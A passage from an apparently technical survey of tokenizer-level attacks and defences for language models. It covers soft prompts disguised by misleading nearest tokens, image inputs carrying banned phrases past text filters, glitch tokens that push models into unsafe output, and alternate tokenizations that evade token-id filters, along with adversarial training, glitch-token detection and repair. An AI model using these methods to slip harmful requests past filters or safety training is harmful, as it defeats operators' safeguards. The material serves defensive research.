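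The random strings are a reason not to treat soft prompts as a substitute for text when assessing a token filter. A soft prompt can show that a network is capable of some behaviour, but an attacker limited to tokens may have no way to produce that behaviour.

### When the nearest tokens spell something else

Khashabi and colleagues showed that replacing each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token can produce text that has nothing to do with what the prompt does. An operator therefore can't reliably inspect a soft prompt by reading that text. The finding also contradicts a simple version of the case against token filters, in which a model treats a vector like the token closest to it.

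They chose five labelling tasks and 62 unrelated texts, which included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. For each pair, they looked for a soft prompt that did the task while its nearest tokens spelled out the unrelated text. This required a second term in the objective:

$$\min_p\ \ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-e(t)\rVert^2}{L}.$$

The first term, $\ell(p)$, is the ordinary loss on the task. In the second, $e(t)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the unrelated text $t$, so the term grows as the prompt moves away from them. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. When $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large value pushes the prompt onto the embeddings of $t$ and ruins the prompt's performance on the task. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used 0.01. They then mapped each prompt vector to the token whose embedding had the highest dot product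 with it, and measured how many words matched $t$.

| Task for GPT-2 Large | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt that spells unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
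| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 1.4% in relative terms, and word overlap was 94%. One prompt for rating film reviews spelled out a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. Some versions had the word "terrible" in the middle of the code, a clue to the real task, but another version matched the code perfectly and rated reviews about as well.

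When the nearest tokens accurately described the task, accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, about the same as with irrelevant text. On two-label film reviews, the loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with only four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. Suppose a vocabulary has just two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (5, 0) and (5, 4) both have a higher dot product with the first token, so both map to it. If a later layer responds strongly to the second coordinate, the model will treat them very differently. Prompt tuning can search the whole region around a token for a vector that produces the desired output, and a deep network can turn a small difference in input into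 a large difference in output in many ways.

A filter that labels vectors by their nearest tokens could therefore approve a harmful prompt whose nearest tokens are innocent, or reject a harmless one whose nearest tokens spell a banned phrase. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest tokens describe a fair process, but the prompt discriminates against a minority.

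Replacing each vector with its nearest token's embedding would work better than naming the vector. The model would then receive the same input as if someone had typed the text, and an ordinary text filter could check it. However, honest customers would lose whatever advantage their soft prompts had over text.

The experiment has limits. Word overlap depends on which token is nearest, not on how near it is. Khashabi and colleagues also searched deliberately for misleading prompts, using simple labelling tasks and a model that is small by current standards. They did not show that a typical vector close to a token behaves unlike that token. They refuted the assumption that the nearest token always identifies a vector's effect, but the broader argument against filters does not depend on that assumption.

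### Who can supply a vector

The evidence so far provides little information about how an attacker would deliver a soft prompt. The attacker needs access to the stage between the tokenizer and the network, and users' access to it varies widely.

| Person | Vectors this person can supply |
|---|---|
| Someone who runs an open-weight model | Any |
| Customer of a service that accepts embeddings | Any the service does not reject |
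| User who can upload images or audio | Those that some image or recording produces |
| User of a text-only interface | Rows of the embedding table, through tokens |

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can feed it any vectors they like, but input sanitization couldn't restrain them anyway, because they can also remove the filter or retrain the model. Sanitization matters when a company hosts the model and outside users send it text, and those users cannot send a soft prompt. A service that lets customers upload their own vectors gives up this protection, because the uploads bypass its text filter.

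Images are the more common exception. In a typical model that accepts images, a vision encoder converts small patches of the image into vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space. Models that accept speech often use an audio encoder in a similar way. The content does not have to pass through the text vocabulary in either case.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined these vectors in several open models. About 60% carried information about the specific image. These lay fairly close to text embeddings, and their nearest tokens often named an object in the picture. The other 40% were much the same for every image, and the researchers could remove them without harming performance. A single vector could combine several details, such as an object, its colour and the letters printed on it. A banned phrase can therefore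 enter as a picture of the words, which gives a text filter no string to match.

Checking the nearest tokens is unreliable for images too. *LatentLens* (2026) found that the closest rows of the embedding table described image patches less well than the closest vectors the network computes for words in context. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) suggests this is because the image encoder has already done a lot of processing, so an image vector carries meaning when it enters the language model. A word's embedding has had no such processing, and its nearest neighbours are mostly variant spellings.

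An image still gives an attacker less control than a soft prompt does. The attacker can set the vectors only indirectly, by choosing pixels, and some vectors may be impossible to produce with any image. Finding an image with a precise effect is also easier with a copy of the model, which users of a closed service do not have. They would have to prepare the image on another model and hope that it also worked on the target.

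### Why soft prompts rarely work on another model

Two models can give the same answers while representing their inputs in different ways. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a small example to show why this protects against soft prompts. Let one model turn an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and compute the output $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights. A second model uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two always agree, because

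$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any change to the input $x$, such as different words, therefore has the same effect on both models. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For example, if $w$ and $\delta$ are both $(1,0)$ and $Q$ is a quarter turn that moves $\delta$ to $(0,1)$, the first output rises by 1 and the second does not change.

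With more dimensions, a random rotation almost always has a similar result. If the attacker chooses the best $\delta$ for the first model, the share of its effect that carries over to the second is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Like the cosines between random vectors in the Qwen3-8B calculation, this share averages zero. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it is typically about 1% in size, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the example explains why transferring an attack is difficult but doesn't predict how often a real attack will transfer.

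Their experiments support this. They tuned soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models, grouped the models into three sets by vector length, and tried each prompt on the other models in its set. The prompts rarely increased harmful output in those other models. But the tuning was unstable, and its success varied a lot between runs even on the original model, which weakens the comparison.

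Closely related models were an exception. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, for 13 versions in all. Soft prompts tuned for one version often worked equally well on another. The versions' internal vectors had stayed similar, with average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and accepts vectors from customers should expect prompts tuned on the public version to work on its own.

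Two earlier research groups had found that harmful images also failed to transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the projectors, which give each model its own way of representing an image. When they instead attacked the vectors after the projector, the attacks did transfer between some models. Some attacks using ordinary images also transfer. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images prepared on one open model succeeded against three older closed models in 17% to 35% of cases on average.

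### Training a model to withstand altered vectors

Developers can also use altered vectors to train a model's defences. In continuous adversarial training, they repeatedly look for small changes to the vectors of a harmful request that make the model more likely to comply, then train it to refuse anyway. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

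$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

For harmful requests, the first term compares the probability of a harmful answer $h$ with that of a safe answer $r$ after the worst change $\delta^*$ that moves each token's vector by at most a fixed distance $\epsilon$. The second term uses ordinary requests and their correct answers $y$ to keep the model useful. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the safety term.

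The method is popular because it takes little compute. A search for harmful text has to try one discrete token after another, while vectors can change smoothly in whatever direction does the most damage. Fu and Wang trained each of their models with seven or eight billion parameters in less than 17 minutes. They then attacked six models with an automated search for harmful text. They also compared the models' answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, using a win rate where 50% means equal quality.

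| Model | Attack success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Attacks became much less successful, but Mistral-7B also lost most of its usefulness. Fu and Wang's version of the training, which also discourages uneven stretching by the embedding table, raised Mistral's win rate to 29.1% while keeping almost the same resistance to this attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the win rate to 29.7%.

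Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss of performance when they applied the same basic method to an earlier version of Mistral-7B. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, they report that average attack success fell from 85% to 10%, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 54.4% to 53.6%. The two groups used different training settings and also measured different things. A model can keep its knowledge and still write much worse answers, which a multiple-choice test would not detect.

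Stronger resistance can also mean a model refuses harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues developed a version that gives extra weight to the hardest training examples. In Llama-3-8B, one form stopped every attack they tried but scored only 65% on 40 simple, harmless queries. Another kept the full score but let 4.5% of attacks through. They used only 40 harmful requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

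Fu and Wang also give a theoretical reason why training on vectors should help against text attacks. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they proved an upper bound on the error an attacker can cause by changing the input. The bound shrinks as training allows larger changes to the vectors. The actual error may not shrink with it, and a regression problem is very different from a harmful conversation, but the measured drop in attack success fits the theory.

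Both groups tested their models only against text, so their results do not show whether the training stops soft prompts. It may not stop them, because it prepares a model for vectors within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a real token's embedding, which was 0.05 in Fu and Wang's experiments. Someone who can supply vectors directly can go beyond that distance, and Schwinn and colleagues set no distance limit on their vectors. The training is more likely to help a company that hosts a model and accepts only text, because it can help the model resist harmful wording that no list of banned tokens would catch.

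## Glitch tokens: vectors that training barely touched

Users of a text-only interface can't supply their own vectors, but the vocabulary may already contain glitch tokens, which are tokens whose vectors the model never properly learned to use. When a glitch token appears in a message, the model may misread it or produce nonsense. A user can trigger one by typing an unusual username, and an operator can often fix the problem by encoding the same characters as different tokens.

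### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, from the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across it during AI safety research, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping tokens by their embeddings and looking up the token nearest the centre of each group, which they expected to be a typical member. Instead, the same few strange strings kept appearing, whatever the group was about.

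Many of these tokens were the ones closest to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. In the open model GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token was 1.003 away. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", it responded as if they had typed "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and rechecked the failures with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. Of these, 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 led to odder replies from GPT-3, including claims not to hear the question, insults and spellings of unrelated words. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been patched.

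In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three older models some examples of copying and then a string to copy. GPT-2 small and GPT-J copied about 20% of 85 glitch tokens, and GPT-2 XL copied 51%. All three copied at least 82% of ordinary words and at least 89% of nonsense strings. The models could therefore copy unfamiliar text made of familiar tokens, but they often failed when the whole string was a single token they had hardly seen in training.

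### How a token misses its training

Developers train the tokenizer and the network separately, often on different text. BPE runs first and creates a token for any string that is frequent enough in its sample. If the developers then leave the kind of text that contains this string out of the network's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary but almost never appears during training.

Readers found a likely example of this in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Several of the strange tokens were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their names were common in Reddit data. But comments containing only a number are an obvious thing to filter out before training a language model. *Glitch Token Catalog (Almost a Full Clear)* searched a public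 recreation of GPT-2's training data and found sources for all but two of the glitch tokens that were still unexplained.

What happens to the vector of an absent token depends on how the model uses its tables. The input embedding $E_k$ of token $k$ affects a prediction only if the token is in the text, so a token that never appears gives training no reason to adjust its row. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay setting $\lambda$, the row of an absent token changes only by

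$$E_k\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,E_k.$$

With a learning rate of $\eta=0.0003$ and weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$, 100,000 steps shrink the row to about 5% of its starting length. Without weight decay, the row keeps its random initial values.

The output table behaves differently, because the model computes a probability for every token at every position. Let $h$ be the network's final vector at some position, $u_k$ the output vector of token $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model gives to that token. If another token is the correct one, a step of basic gradient descent changes $u_k$ to

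$$u_k\leftarrow u_k-\eta\,p_k\,h.$$

Each step moves $u_k$ slightly away from $h$, which makes the token less likely next time. A common token's vector also moves toward $h$ whenever that token is the right answer, but an absent token is never the right answer. The vectors of all absent tokens are therefore pushed away from the same $h$ vectors and tend to end up pointing in similar directions, whatever the tokens' text means.

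GPT-2 uses one table for input and output, so training on the output side changes even the rows of tokens that never appear as input. GPT-J has separate tables, and this difference complicates any simple rule about where glitch tokens lie. Rumbelow and Watkins found them nearest the centroid in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but among the farthest tokens in GPT-2 XL, at a distance of about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. They suggested that the models' different starting values might be the cause.

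### Finding them without testing every token

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these signs of missing training to build a detection method. They first set aside control tokens, fragments of characters, and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from text. They then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained their vectors look. If the model has a separate input table, they use the length of each embedding as the indicator, since weight decay leaves unused rows short. If the model uses one table for both input and output, they remove a component that all the vectors share, then compare each vector with the average vector of tokens known to be unused, such as the placeholders that pad a table to a round size.

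In the last step, Land and Bartolo tested the model's behaviour by prompting it to repeat the top 2% of candidates. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. The method takes little compute because the ranking uses only the weights and the model has to run on only that 2% of tokens. They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained.

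Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used clustering instead. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models and three tokenizers. When they plotted Llama 2's token embeddings in two dimensions, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. Their method, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests each cluster for glitch tokens. It keeps the suspicious clusters and repeats the process until nothing changes. Testing every token usually took more than a week, while GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time. They reported that up to 99% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision), and that it found 63% of all glitch tokens on average (recall).

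Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, searched for uncertainty instead of a pattern in the embeddings. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and measure the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H(t)=-\sum_v p(v\mid t)\log p(v\mid t).$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. Measuring it for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token and uses the model's gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest entropy and repeats. The search stays local because a gradient gives a good estimate only for small changes in a vector.

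Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models. They counted a token only if the model failed to repeat it under three different prompts.

| Glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 130 | 302 |
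| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

On average, only about 4% of GlitchHunter's candidates were glitch tokens, far below the precision Li and colleagues reported. The stricter definition may explain part of this gap. GlitchMiner found 11% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's simpler method on average, but the simpler method found more on Qwen2.5-7B, and also on Llama-3.1-8B when each could test only 1,000 candidates. GlitchMiner may also miss a token that the model confidently misreads, because such a mistake can have low entropy. ChatGPT, for example, reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

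A fourth method, *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), uses a classifier trained to recognise unusual activity inside the network. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect precision and recall. Unlike the other three methods, GlitchProber needs a sample of known glitch tokens to learn from.

Operators can also test every token in the vocabulary. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests in which a model has to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Running each test once on all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary produces about 745,000 answers. That takes a lot of computing, but the operator has to do it only once for each version of the model.

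### How common they are

Estimates of the number of glitch tokens differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because researchers use different definitions.

| Source | What counts | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Looks under-trained, and the model almost never repeats it | 0.1–1% |
| Li and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or length | 4.3%, over three vocabularies |
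| GlitchPatch, ten models | Fails repetition | 6.8–9.6% |
| GlitchPatch, ten models | Fails repetition, spelling or length | 11.9–19.5% |

The last two rows come from *GlitchPatch* (2026), in which Tang, Qi and colleagues ran one test of each kind on every token. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens they labelled as glitches failed only the length test. They argue that this test still detects a fault in particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it.

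The broad definitions include tokens that are not under-trained. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to be missing from the training data. One of their examples is "wurden", a common German word that Llama-2-13B repeated as "werden".

Missing training data also can't easily explain why models with the same vocabulary fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues found that the glitch tokens of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which were trained on the same data, overlapped by only 34%. In the GlitchPatch tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on 15,878. Some of these failures are probably ordinary spelling mistakes that a more capable model avoids. Land and Bartolo's narrower figure is therefore the better estimate of how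 many tokens training barely touched, because the higher figures include tokens that a model mishandles for other reasons.

### Why glitch tokens are near each other

In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "oreAndOnline" are both about 0.063 from the centroid, so they can be at most about 0.126 from each other. The first is a Reddit username, and the second looks like a fragment of an online shop's code. Their meanings are unrelated, but both are near the centroid, probably because the model had little training on either.

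Tokens near the centroid are also close to everything else. If $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings of two tokens picked at random and $\mu$ is the centroid, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2,$$

because the differences from the average cancel out when we multiply them together and average over all pairs. Two typical GPT-J tokens are therefore about $\sqrt2$, or 1.4, apart, while a token at the centroid is only about 1.0 from either of them. A token that the model knows almost nothing about can easily be one of the nearest neighbours of a token it knows well.

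Cosine similarity has the same problem if the embeddings share a component. Suppose two tokens each have a cosine of 0.5 with the centroid, and the remaining parts of their vectors are at right angles to each other. Their cosine with each other is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so both are more similar to a token at the centroid than to each other.

Rumbelow and Watkins found many glitch tokens among the nearest neighbours of almost every token they tried. They first noticed this with a few words that GPT-3 kept producing by mistake, and it seemed significant until they got similar lists for other tokens. A reader told them that the pattern is a known effect called hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others.

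Closeness between embeddings may still affect behaviour. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat one glitch token, it sometimes produced another that it would not repeat on request, as if it had confused the two. They couldn't check whether those tokens were neighbours in GPT-3 because OpenAI had not published its embeddings. Even if the tokens were neighbours, confusing two vectors because the model has learned neither is different from learning to use both for the same purpose.

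Zhan and colleagues found that the ordinary token nearest to a forged control token could restore an attack on Llama-3.1-8B. This result calls for caution, because the tokens nearest to a control token might be under-trained ones that are close to everything. No study seems to have shown whether they are, and both Land and Bartolo and the GlitchMiner team leave control tokens out of their searches for under-trained tokens. Someone could check by measuring how under-trained the successful substitutes are, then trying equally under-trained tokens far from the control token. If those worked just as well, the attack would depend on the model's reaction to an unfamiliar vector, not on resemblance to the control token.

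### Repairing a token by splitting it differently

Glitch tokens are still a problem in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. One of their examples is "fortawesome", a single token that made a model describe a game about building forts. Adding a space in the middle split the text into ordinary tokens, and the model then correctly described a library of icons.

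One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the BPE merge that creates it, so that the same letters reach the model in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens, or 37% of the total. But the change also broke about 10,300 normal tokens, or 10% of them, and left the model with more glitch tokens than before. The same problem occurs in Qwen3.8-27B, where deleting the glitch token "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building the normal token "Infrastructure".

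GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and changes its output. If $T(x)$ is the usual sequence of ids for a text $x$, $R$ is the replacement step and $D$ turns ids back into text, then every replacement has to satisfy

$$D(R(T(x)))=D(T(x)).$$

For each glitch token, a program looks for other ways to spell the same bytes using only normal tokens. It ranks the options with a quick estimate and tries the best eight in full prompts. An option $p$ must pass three basic tests, and then receives a score from twelve more:

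$$U(p)=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}.$$

Here $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of tests that the original token failed and the replacement passes, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number that only the original passed. The original passed $m_+$ tests, and the replacement adds $\Delta$ tokens to the input. Suppose the original passed three tests, and a replacement fixes six others, breaks none and adds two tokens. Its score is $0.5-0-0.005=0.495$, above the required minimum of 0.05. If it also broke one of the three, its score would fall to −0.17 and the program would reject it. The best replacement must pass four more tests before it goes into a lookup table. When the model is in use, the software only has to look up each id in this table.

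Earlier repairs change the model itself. GlitchProber adjusts the model's internal activity. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small trained components that switch on when a glitch token appears. Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on ten models.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Rate in the method's own paper |
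|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 24.6% | 50.1% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | not given |
| GlitchCleaner | Added components | 70.7% | 86.9% |
| GlitchPatch | Token ids in the input | 85.1% | 85.1% |

GlitchPatch's designers ran this comparison, and two of the rival methods did worse in it than in their own papers. GlitchPatch also chooses its replacements using the same three kinds of task as the final evaluation, though with different wording. On other tasks involving glitch tokens, such as answering questions about a name or completing code, it raised accuracy from 45% to 68%, compared with 58% for the best rival, but many errors remained.

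GlitchPatch never replaces the ids of normal tokens, so it broke none of them. The table took between 22 minutes and about two hours to build on eight high-end processors and added less than 0.1% to the average response time. It has to be rebuilt whenever the model's weights change. Some glitch tokens also have no alternative spelling. In Qwen3.8-27B, these made up 5% of the glitch tokens and were mostly very short pieces of text or single bytes.

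Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues reported that prompts exploiting glitch tokens produced unsafe output 96% of the time on average, and that GlitchEdit cut this to 3%. The GlitchPatch tests inserted glitch tokens into a different set of harmful requests. Models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these requests before the repair and 6.1% afterwards, even though the text was the same.

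Replacing a glitch token's id works because the fault is in particular rows of the embedding table. The model no longer receives the faulty vector, and it can usually process the pieces that replace the token. The third premise of the case against filters, that permitted inputs can have the same effect as the forbidden one, is false for most glitch tokens. Replacement also keeps the user's text, which a filter that deleted the string would lose.

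An attacker has far fewer ways to get the effect of a glitch token than to forge a message boundary or rephrase a banned request. GlitchPatch left 3,681 glitch tokens, about 1.5% of the vocabulary, unrepaired in Qwen3.8-27B, and the operator has a list of them.

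## The same string split into different tokens

A model can usually understand a string split into smaller tokens, even if its tokenizer would not normally split it that way. Replacing a glitch token with smaller pieces works only because of this ability. It also means that banning a word's token id may not block the word, because the model may still recognise it from other tokens that spell it.

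### Counting the tokenizations

A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring characters, and a tokenization either cuts the string at a gap or doesn't. If the vocabulary contained every substring, every combination of cuts would be valid, and the string would have

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

tokenizations. The word "cat" with a leading space has four characters and three gaps, so it would have $2^3=8$. One of these has no cuts, three have one cut, three have two, and one cuts the string into single characters.

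Real vocabularies lack most substrings, so a word has fewer tokenizations than it would if every substring were a token. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the example of a vocabulary that contains the single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word "revolution". The word can be one token, or each of the three fragments can be either one token or separate letters. This gives $1+2\times2\times2=9$ tokenizations, compared with 512 if every substring were available. But the numbers multiply from word to word, so a message of 20 such words would have $9^{20}$ tokenizations, or about 12 quintillion.

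A filter that searches for particular token ids can miss a forbidden string, because it can't list every way the string can be split into tokens. Converting the ids back into text and searching that avoids the problem, because every tokenization of the string spells the same text.

### How well models understand unusual splits

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics and general knowledge. They changed only how the prompts were tokenized, splitting them either randomly into smaller pieces than the canonical tokenization uses or into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

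| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weaker results look better than they are because they include what a model would score by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the prompt was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing alone would get about 25% of the questions right.

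Some unusual splits improved performance. The Llama tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting computer code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at choosing the correct description of the code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Different tokenizations of the same text can therefore affect the model differently, even when it can interpret all of them.

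Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, seemed at first to lack this ability. When the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 received a request split into single characters, they wrote garbled replies in which at most 32% of the words were common English words. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning, when a model learns from examples of requests and good responses.

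To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues repeated this stage on a small Llama model and changed one feature at a time. With the usual chat template, 79% of the words in its replies to single-character requests were common English words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked. With no template to separate the request from the response, the figure fell to 7%. It was 18% when they kept the template but filled both turns with consecutive parts of one ordinary response.

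Two further tests suggest an explanation. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated unusually split words 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0% of the time. But neither version was much better than chance at telling an unusually split word from a real misspelling. The base model apparently interprets the request correctly but treats it as full of spelling mistakes and continues in the same style. On this account, the ability to interpret such requests comes from the original training, and instruction tuning only teaches the model to reply fluently whatever the request looks like.

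Models' ability to handle unusual token splits varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits lowered the average score by 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Splitting text into single characters lowered Llama's score by 41%. Scores fell less in English than in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Longer inputs can't explain most of the loss, because it largely persisted when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5% of the canonical length.

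They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, each split in many ways, and report that this made the model more robust in other languages. Their figures show only that the model got better at the task, because the gap between accuracy with random splits and accuracy with normal tokenization stayed about the same. In the best version, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal tokenization.

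### How the first layers rebuild a word

Models can understand unusual splits because their early layers combine a word's pieces into a vector that represents the whole word, a process called detokenization. This happens constantly in ordinary use, since most vocabularies have no single token for rarer words.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked inside Llama-2-7B for whole words rebuilt from their pieces. They took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. At layer 15, the closest row belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. The table has about 32,000 rows, so chance can't explain these matches. The same method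 also recovered the original word for about 40% of words with a typing error, such as two swapped letters.

Words with no token of their own have no row to compare with. To test these words, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at each word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word correctly in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may not rebuild those words at a single position, or it may do so in a way the test fails to detect.

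Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which parts of the network do the rebuilding. They measured success by comparing the model's vector for a split word with its vector for the same word as one token, near the end of the network:

$$c=\cos\big(h_{\text{split}},\,h_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the vector at the last piece. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, both vectors came from layer 30. This measure also tracked the model's behaviour. Among the fifth of split words with the highest $c$, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

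Where a word is split can determine whether a model still recognizes it. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft".

A follow-up experiment paired a split that worked with one that failed and copied internal vectors from the first run into the second. For example, "po" and "or" rebuilt "poor" well, but "err" and "or" rebuilt "error" badly. Both splits end in "or", so the difference has to come from the first piece, and only attention can carry information from the first piece to the last. Copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the average gap between such pairs.

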